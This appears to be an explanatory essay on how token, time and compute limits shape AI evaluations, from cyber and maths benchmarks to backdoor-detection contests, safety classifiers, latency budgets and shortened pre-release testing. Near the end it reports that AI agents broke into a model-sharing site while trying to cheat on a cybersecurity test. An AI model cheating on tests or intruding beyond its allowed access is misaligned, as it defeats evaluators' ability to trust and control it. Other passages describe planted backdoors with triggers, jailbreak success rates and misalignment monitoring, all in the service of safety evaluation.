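On three benchmarks, the newer models' curves also rose faster once the models began solving tasks. The rank correlation between release date and this slope was 0.94 on the hacking exercises, where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. It was 0.6 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, so about 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models were in the expected order. On the other three benchmarks in this analysis, it was 0.2 or less. The claim that newer models make better use of extra tokens is therefore well supported for hacking, plausible for two other kinds of task and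 unsupported for the rest. AISI's later post adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

That post also explains why a small budget hurts strong models most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it. Longer tasks took more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where a new model could outperform an old one. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

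AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models on cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so the apparent speed of progress also depends on the budget.

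The direction of this effect is more reliable than the figures. In an earlier post, AISI said the longest task in its cyber suite was 12 hours long, and a 14-hour horizon would be longer than that. It also reported that two of the newest models had success rates near 100 percent on the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 2 hours at that budget.

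### Reasons for caution about the study

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Its margin of error, 11.0 points, is almost as large as the gain, and the margin for Humanity's Last Exam is not much better. These results show that a typical budget can hide a large gain, but they are poor estimates of its size.

Some of the improvement comes from repeated submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Someone who asks an AI system an expert question normally has no answer key, so the lower figure is more relevant to that use. Even this figure is generous, because an attempt counts as a success if any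 of its submissions is right.

A flat curve can also result from a different limit. To keep models from repeatedly submitting the same answer, the researchers stopped an attempt when a second language model judged that at least three submissions in a row had the same meaning. On HealthBench this rule ended at least 99.5 percent of attempts, so hardly any came near the cap of 10 million tokens. The near-zero gain shows that the models stopped producing new answers in this setup, but it is weak evidence of what they could do if made to use the 10 million tokens. On TerminalBench without feedback, by contrast, about a third of attempts ended because the budget ran out.

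Evaluators can also divide the same token total between attempts in different ways. One might run a single long attempt at each task, while another runs ten short ones and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Two evaluators who both report "10 million tokens" may therefore have run quite different tests. Using ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, where three of the newer models did worse.

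### When the better system loses at a small budget

A low score does the most damage when an evaluator uses it to decide which systems to test further. Consider two invented systems and a rule that removes any system that scores below 38 percent at 1 million tokens:

| System | Score at 1 million tokens | Score at 10 million tokens | Passes the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 45% | yes |
| Y | 35% | 60% | no |

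The evaluator keeps X and never learns that Y would have beaten it by 15 points. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, Y reaches the cut-off at about 1.3 million tokens and overtakes X at about 1.8 million, so a slightly larger budget would have reversed the result.

The evaluator could have noticed the problem without running a longer test. On the same assumption, X went from 38.5 to 40 percent between 0.5 and 1 million tokens, while Y went from 27.5 to 35. Y's curve was rising five times as fast, which is a good reason to keep testing it. Y may still not overtake X, because its curve could flatten at any point.

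Real models also change rank when the token limit changes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per answer. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Verma also used, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4 percent, against 48.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 92.3 percent and LLaMA had fallen below second place. Both leads were far too large to be due to chance. On the two harder benchmarks, GPT-OSS also came first at 4,096 tokens, but its lead over LLaMA was small enough to be due to chance.

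Unfinished answers explain some of the differences. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 59.7 percent of Qwen-3 32B's answers but only 0.5 percent of LLaMA's. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-OSS had the highest overall score at that cap, but Qwen came first on the problems that all four models finished. Both rankings are valid, but the overall one measures how well models answer within 4,096 tokens, while the other measures how well they solve problems when the cap doesn't interfere, though only on problems easy enough for every model to finish.

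The same paper also reports that the answers to 3 to 19 percent of questions went from right to wrong as the budget grew, even among finished answers, and attributes this to "overthinking". That explanation is doubtful, because the researchers used settings meant to make a model's output the same every time, and a cap that only cuts off text can't change an answer that ended before reaching it. Random variation between runs is a more likely cause, and it gives no reason to prefer small budgets.

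*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect with six other models. It rescored their answers under tighter caps, counting any answer over the cap as wrong. The models averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens without a practical limit, and their accuracy fell at very different rates as the cap tightened. A tight cap therefore favours models that write briefly, whether or not they are better at solving the problems.

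### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published results obtained within a fixed budget and outside it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official run, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

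When Epoch AI released the benchmark in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 in the official run, or 3 percent, and four other models had solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five:

| Conjecture | Official run | Solved in, across all attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
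| 74 | solved for $218 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | solved for $247 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | over the limit, not counted | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official 3 percent is a lower bound. Every solution to the last three conjectures cost more than $300, so the limit excluded all of them. But the budget explains only part of the difference. Astra solved conjectures 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so it might have missed them even with a larger limit. It also made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any, which suggests that a moderately larger budget would not have changed the result much.

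Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. That is about $10,000 per solved conjecture in the official run and at least $44,000 across all attempts. The announcement reports the two sets of results separately and limits its claim about the score to what Astra did "in this scaffold, at this budget". Readers can compare the five models on equal terms and still see that one of them could do more.

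The limit could easily have hidden the difference between the models. Both solutions in the official run cost more than $200, so with a $200 limit Astra might have scored zero like the others. (It might also have worked faster if it had known that it had less to spend.)

As with ARC Prize's cap, the result depended on token prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so Epoch AI used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and removed the solution to conjecture 1 because it had cost $405. They could not correct for the incorrect spending figures Astra received during the test. Its budget tool showed about $160 when it had really spent $300, so the tool gave it no reason to hurry.

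Two months later, many more of the problems had been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including solutions from outside Epoch AI. Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A reader who took the September scores as the limit of what could soon be solved would have been wrong, although these solutions don't show what Astra would do with more money.

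### The case for a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom argue for a fixed, disclosed budget because announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. A company that makes a thousand attempts and announces the one success can't be compared with one that tried once. This problem disappears if the organiser gives every model the same limit and reports every failure.

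A fixed budget also makes results comparable over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly for this reason. According to AISI, success rates without the cap were so high that it could no longer calculate time horizons. The cap made the test hard enough to separate the models, which is a reasonable way to rank them, but the resulting horizons don't measure the longest task a model can do.

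Cost is the most practical argument. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points on its cyber tasks, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning. The amounts can still be modest. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

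Irregular proposes choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. The method helps a user find where money is best spent, but it is a bad way to find the limit of a model's ability. On FrontierMath Erdős, the cost per solved conjecture was much lower in the official run, but three of the five solutions were found outside that run.

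Small budgets also matter in their own right, because most users won't spend 50 million tokens on a task, and neither will many people who want to misuse a model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the lower end of the curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the upper end what well-funded groups could.

### Reporting a range of budgets

A curve keeps most of these advantages because every fixed-budget score is a point on it. Readers can look up the score at 1 million tokens, or look at the scores for the largest budgets if they are worried about a well-funded attacker.

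An evaluator doesn't need a separate run for each budget, because one long attempt contains the shorter ones. The evaluator can record when the model first succeeded, as AISI did. If the model gives only one answer at the end, the evaluator can cut its reasoning off at several points and ask for an answer at each. *LLM Complexity* (2026) did this at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. This second method gives credit for unfinished reasoning, so scores at small budgets can be higher than on a test that counts every unfinished answer as wrong.

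Neither method shows exactly what the model would do if it were told it had a smaller budget, as the misleading budget display in Epoch AI's test illustrates. An evaluator who needs an accurate score at a particular small budget should run the test at that budget.

Plotting a model's score against its budget takes a long run, and evaluators don't have the resources to do one for every model and task. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. It is also looking for ways to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, which it lists as an open question. Until such predictions work, a sensible compromise is to run all models at the same budget, report the slope of each curve at the cap, and give larger budgets to the models that are still improving.

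Stating the limit is easy, but many publishers don't do it. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that describe how models were tested on these benchmarks, including reports from AI companies and public leaderboards. They found no token budget in 42 and no time limit in 47. Readers of those sources can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the limit.

### Judging usefulness and ruling out danger

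A low-budget score may be all that someone who wants to use a model needs. If a company plans to use at most 1 million tokens per task, X is the better choice in the example above, and Y's 60 percent at 10 million is irrelevant. The test budget matches the system limit, so the score measures what the company would get. If the company later raises its limit, it can test Y then, and it has lost only the benefit of a better model in the meantime.

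A test with a low token budget can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, but it can't rule that ability out, because an attacker can choose a larger budget. A model that fails at 1 million tokens might succeed at 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous capability.

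A large budget makes a negative result more convincing but not conclusive. The curve may have levelled off because of how the evaluator ran the test, as on HealthBench, and better tools might make it rise again. The evaluator may also have made too few attempts. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, five attempts will all fail about 77 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, that would cost about $600.

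An evaluator can still make a limited claim, for example that a model failed repeated attempts with a given set of tools and a budget larger than a lone criminal is likely to spend. Such a claim needs an expiry date because, as tokens get cheaper, the same criminal can afford a longer attempt with the same model.

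## Which safety evaluations and safeguards a limit can exclude

A latency limit can itself be a safety test. Suppose a camera watches a table saw, and software stops the blade when a hand comes within 60 centimetres of it. A hand moving at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in 400 milliseconds. If the blade takes 250 milliseconds to stop, the software has 150 milliseconds to detect the hand. A detector that recognises every hand but takes 200 milliseconds stops the blade 50 milliseconds too late.

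This detector would rank first in an untimed accuracy test, but a 150-millisecond limit would exclude it. The simulated car that crashed on most of its routes when its plans were late is a similar case. The argument holds as long as the evaluator derives the limit from the hazard and times the whole system under realistic load. Even then, passing shows only that a detector responds in time, and it may still fail to detect a hand.

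Other limits work against safety by cutting tests short or leaving no time for safeguards. Published contest rules document some of these exclusions. Others are only possibilities, inferred from how limits work rather than from a recorded case.

### Rare failures

The saw's owner would want to know whether the detector misses one hand in a thousand or one in a million. Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials, and the test budget limits the number.

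If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that a clean test leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a test sends a model 10 queries a second for 24 hours, or 864,000 in total, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/864,000, or about 3.5 per million. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, there could be anywhere from zero to about 350 failures daily.

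To rule out more than one failure a day, the evaluator would need 300 million trials without a failure, which would take 347 days at the same speed or one day on 347 copies of the system. Cutting the test budget from a day to an hour would allow only 36,000 trials, enough to rule out only rates above about 8,300 failures a day. A gate on throughput can help because a faster system finishes the same number of trials sooner.

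The rule assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. If the 864,000 trials consist of 1,000 prompts repeated 864 times each, they provide little evidence about other prompts. The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Language models strain the first assumption. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also showed how much a test can miss when it asks each question only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models and compared each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones:

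| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A program judged the answers, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer through error alone. The error rate for Olmo must be lower, because even if all of its 17.9 percent were false alarms, the program would have wrongly flagged only about two in every 100,000 answers. Unless it makes this mistake more often with other models, most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

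Sampling every request 10,000 times is too expensive for most evaluators, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method. They sample from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification:

estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · t(xᵢ)/m(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of x is t(x) under the original model and m(x) under the modified one. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the modified model gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 samples from the modified model will be harmful, and each is weighted by t(x)/m(x), which is 0.001. The estimate is then 0.05/500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95 percent chance of finding no harmful answer.

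In their tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator may not have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a modified one, and keep shifting the budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare failure.

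Both methods estimate how often a failure happens on inputs the evaluator already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures across many more inputs. For each test query, they measured the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones.

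They found that this worst probability grows as the number of queries rises. When it is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks in size by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for 100,000.

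When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of how dangerous the worst query would be, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

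The forecasts have only been checked for fairly small increases in scale. Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while 100 million uses is more than 100,000 times larger than a test of 900 queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats such forecasts as a complement to precise estimates for individual events, which seems right. A forecast can show that a clean test of 900 queries is not reassuring, but it can't replace a larger test.

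### Time limits in verification contests

Neural network verification can prove that a failure never happens within a defined set of inputs, which sampling can't do. A program called a verifier either proves that the network behaves correctly on every input in the set or finds one where it doesn't. It might prove, for example, that changing an image by less than a certain amount never alters the network's answer.

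These proofs can take days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers in which every check has a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its time limits, which can total at most six hours.

One benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 186 checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The limit is now 116 seconds per check, which has nothing to do with aircraft and is just the contest's six hours divided by 186 and rounded down. Another benchmark covers networks that classify messages to medical chatbots and questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its proposers randomly selected 1,080 checks with a limit of 20 seconds each, which also adds up to six hours.

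The verifiers took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start, so startup alone would have used over half of a 20-second limit for the slowest one. The organisers measure this time and adjust the limits for it.

A check that runs out of time scores 0 points, a correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one loses 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has a more than 93.75 percent chance of being correct. This scoring is sensible for a safety tool because "unknown" scores much better than a false proof.

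Readers can still misinterpret the unknowns. Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran the contest's winning verifier on 60,000 checks of image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of them timed out. These are the results for two of the networks, each with 10,000 images:

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust if every timed-out check could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
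| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The first network looks nearly six points more robust, but the second could turn out more robust if the verifier had time to finish. The proved figures are budget-censored, like a language model's score under a token cap. Here the error is on the cautious side, because an unfinished proof makes a network look less safe than it may be.

Kaulen then built a contest benchmark with 60 checks, of which 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds and another 18 had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The six-hour cap leaves an average of at most 600 seconds for each of these 36 checks, so they can't all run for 1,000 seconds.

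The exclusion is documented, but the reason for it is only partly clear. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the six-hour cap, though they mention the high cost of running every entry on rented machines. Another group set a short limit for its benchmark to encourage fast verification, since a check that takes days is "often hard to justify, particularly in safety-critical scenarios". That argument is good for engineers who have to repeat the proof every time they retrain the network, but weaker for a network that will fly on aircraft unchanged for years, where a few days of computing would be a small part of the cost.

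### Defences that a leaderboard cannot test

Because proofs are so slow, many researchers instead attack a network with tiny changes to images, chosen to cause errors, and count how often it makes a mistake. On one of RobustBench's leaderboards for image classifiers, an ordinary network classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since a stronger attack might have succeeded. This makes a small test budget more dangerous here than in verification, because a network looks safe when an attack runs out of time but only unproved when a verifier does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attacks by giving each the same amount of computation, measured in passes through the network. It keeps the best result each attack finds, even if the attack later moves on to a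 worse one. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the budget was large enough to find a network's weaknesses.

RobustBench goes further and excludes some defences altogether. One of its rules bars any classifier that runs an optimisation loop before answering, for example by repeatedly adjusting an image to undo possible tampering. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) exclude these defences because they are hard to test, not because they are slow. Standard attacks calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer. The loop makes this calculation very difficult or extremely compute-intensive, so a fair test requires a researcher to design an attack for that one defence.

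Two other rules exclude classifiers with random components and those whose answers barely respond to small changes in the input. A standard attack may fail against either kind even if the defence is weak. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable leaderboard to one that accepted every defence but might greatly overestimate some. They acknowledge that these restrictions could bias the ranking, and they plan to lift them if reliable standard tests become available. In April 2025 the site still referred to all three rules.

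The rules can be justified, because a defence that wrongly tops a leaderboard may end up in products, but they exclude some methods that might work. Croce and colleagues write that randomness can improve robustness and help with proofs. The leaderboard is therefore a ranking of defences that are easy to test, and a defence's absence from it is not evidence for or against that defence.

### NIST's tests for hidden backdoors

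Someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting such backdoors. Developers submit detectors to NIST, which runs them on a secret collection of trained models, only some of which have backdoors.

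According to NIST's *System Architecture*, a detector gets 36 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 112 gigabytes of memory. Developers can first try it on a small public dataset with a limit of 30 minutes. The server kills any job that reaches either limit. NIST calls the detector once for each model, so the time available per model depends on the size of the collection. A detector that needs an hour per model would get through 36 models, but to finish a collection of 360 it would have to average six minutes per model.

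The rule therefore leaves out detectors that examine each model slowly, however good they are. NIST doesn't explain why it chose 36 hours, but the queue is one plausible reason. The server runs three official jobs at a time, so twelve detectors that each used the full limit would occupy it for six days. If so, the limit was set to suit the test server. A company that wants to check one downloaded model before using it could easily let a detector run for a week, and the best detector for that purpose might be too slow to finish NIST's test.

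### Studies that computing power cannot shorten

Some safety questions depend on what people do with a model. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial on whether AI models help novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. The trial had 153 participants and ran from June to August 2025. More GPUs would not have shortened it, because people take time to learn laboratory work and cells take time to grow.

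The researchers also could not have saved much by making the trial smaller. Suppose half the participants have help from an AI model, half don't, and about half of each group succeed at a task. With 153 people, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 16 percentage points. Halving it would take around 600 people. With 40 people, the margin would be about 31 points, so the trial could detect only a huge effect.

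The trial took place, but a rule that every evaluation must finish within two weeks would have excluded it. A time limit like this would push evaluators towards substitutes such as a written test of laboratory knowledge, which a model can finish in minutes. The trial tested whether beginners could use the model's knowledge at the bench, which a written test doesn't show. A model could do well on one and poorly on the other, for example if it gives correct instructions that beginners can't follow.

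However, the trial's results came out about six months after it ended, when the models it had tested were at least six months old. A developer who waited for such a trial before every release would release very few models. It makes more sense to run long trials alongside faster tests, and to use each trial to check how well the faster tests predict what people can do.

### Safeguards use up time too

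A limit can also work against the safeguards that a model needs. Suppose a company wants answers within 500 milliseconds and compares two invented models, of which the larger is more accurate. Before the user sees an answer, a checker that takes 110 milliseconds has to approve it:

| Configuration | Latency | Within 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 420 ms | yes |
| Larger model with checker | 530 ms | no |
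| Smaller model alone | 350 ms | yes |
| Smaller model with checker | 460 ms | yes |

If the company times the models alone, both meet the 500-millisecond limit and it picks the larger one. When it later adds the checker, the total time exceeds the limit. By then it may have built a product around the larger model, and removing the checker is the easiest way to get back under the limit. If the company had timed the models with the checker from the start, it would have picked the smaller one.

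How likely a limit is to exclude a safeguard depends on how much computation the safeguard needs, and that amount has fallen a lot. In 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers that screen users' queries to its AI model, Claude, and Claude's answers. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how developers screen their traffic, reports that in a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get harmful answers, these classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased computation by 23.7 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of real queries.

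Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these costs limited how practical the system was to deploy. Anthropic still used it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so this is evidence of pressure on a safeguard and not of an exclusion. Cunningham and colleagues then compared an earlier system with three newer ones. The failures in this table are serious ones that paid testers found:

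| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Serious failures per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the computation the earlier classifiers used, not of the computation used to run Claude. If the earlier ones added 23.7 percent to the model's computation, the newest would add about 0.8 percent. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, which *Exstill* also reports.

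Most of the saving comes from avoiding unnecessary computation. In the two-classifier system, the first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent to a second, which uses three times as much compute. On average, the system uses about 43 percent (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The newest system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

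The evidence that cost fell is stronger than the evidence that safety improved. The newest system's rate of 5.1 failures per million is based on one failure in about 198,000 queries. The 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about 24 per million (4.7/n for one failure in n queries), which is higher than the earlier system's measured rate. The bound also assumes independent random trials, which these were not, because the testers were trying to break the system. The newest system refuses more often than the two intermediate ones, and the earlier system in this comparison already refused far less than 0.38 percent of queries. At 100 million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 percent still means 50,000 refusals a day.

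These figures measure computation rather than the delay that a latency gate checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic estimated the original overhead from the average number of tokens in 1,000 real exchanges, without timing responses. If delay rose in proportion to computation, a 420-millisecond model would take about 520 milliseconds with 23.7 percent overhead, failing the 500-millisecond limit, and about 424 with 1 percent, passing it. In practice, the increase in delay can differ widely from the increase in computation. A classifier that runs on separate hardware while the model is still writing may add hardly any delay, while one that waits for the complete answer adds its full running time.

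A sequence of checks also affects tail latency more than the average suggests. Suppose an answer takes 420 milliseconds without the second stage, which adds 110 milliseconds, and the system sends 5.5 percent of answers to that stage. Those answers take 530 milliseconds, but the average is only 426. The system passes a 500-millisecond limit at the 90th percentile and fails it at the 95th.

Developers can avoid the delay by checking answers after sending them. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes does this to keep latency low when it runs its safety reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks the rules. Smaller classifiers select the content for the reasoner to check. A late check can still help a company find and ban people who misuse a model, but it can't take back an answer that the user has already read. A latency gate that times only the answer does not penalize either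 arrangement.

Monitoring can be expensive even when it adds no delay. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment whenever outside users have it use tools, and *Exstill* reports that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant. A limit on cost per task could therefore count against a monitored system.

### Protecting safeguards and safety tests from the filter

The simplest remedy is to apply every gate to the model with all the safeguards it will have in use. The evaluator should measure accuracy on the same configuration, because refusals affect usefulness as well as safety. If developers can switch off a safeguard to pass a speed test, the test no longer measures the speed of the actual product.

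If a safeguard doesn't exist yet when a team chooses its model, the team can reserve time for it. With a total limit of 500 milliseconds and 110 reserved for checking, the model gets 390, so the team can immediately rule out a model that takes 420. The reserve should include a margin, because the safeguard may be slower than planned.

Once the model and the checker both exist, the team has to time them together, because adding up separate measurements is not quite enough. Suppose the model stays within 390 milliseconds on 99 percent of requests and the checker stays within 110 on 99 percent. The model can be late on up to 1 percent of requests and the checker on another 1 percent, so the total is only certain to stay within 500 milliseconds on 98 percent.

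The team also has to decide what happens when the checker is late. If the system releases the answer unchecked, it meets the latency limit by dropping the safeguard when the server is busy. If it withholds the answer, some users wait longer or get nothing. For a system that could give dangerous instructions, withholding is the better default, and a latency test should count withheld answers as late.

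The remedy for safety tests is to exempt them from the limits on ordinary comparisons. This need not increase the total testing time. If a thorough safety test takes 100 hours, testing 20 candidates would take 2,000 hours. If the gates and a performance test first reduce the field to three, the safety tests take 300 hours. The filter then determines which systems get the long test without shortening it. The evaluator must not count an unfinished safety test as a pass and should report it as unknown, as the verification contest does.

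An exemption can still require a lot of computing. For the wider of Kaulen's two networks, 1,433 checks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, or about 400 hours in total. Extending the limit to 10,000 seconds per check could take another 3,600 hours, or about a day and a half on 100 machines, and some checks might still not finish.

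## Who decides how much testing a model gets

The company that develops a commercial AI model usually decides how long anyone can test it before release, because it controls access to the model and chooses the release date. Testers have to work within that time, whatever question they are trying to answer. Outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

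### Shortened tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds that the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's safety staff and outside groups.

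OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks.

The point about automation is reasonable for tests that computers can run unattended, since 100 machines can get through 10,000 questions in about a hundredth of the time one machine would take. But automation helps much less when people have to read long transcripts or adapt their tools to a new model, and it couldn't have shortened the biology trial with human participants. Calendar time is a rough measure of effort, since a large team can do more in a week than a small one in a month. The report is good evidence that testers had less time, but it doesn't show how much less testing they did.

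The timing of tests is another problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a site for sharing AI models while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the earlier testing, but the argument is sound, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model the company is already using internally.

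### A minimum in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has taken the opposite approach and told developers how much testing they should at least allow. The safety chapter of its code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models is the work of independent experts appointed by the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list what companies that sign must give their evaluation teams:

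| Resource | What the team must get |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Staff | Adequate numbers, with technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question |
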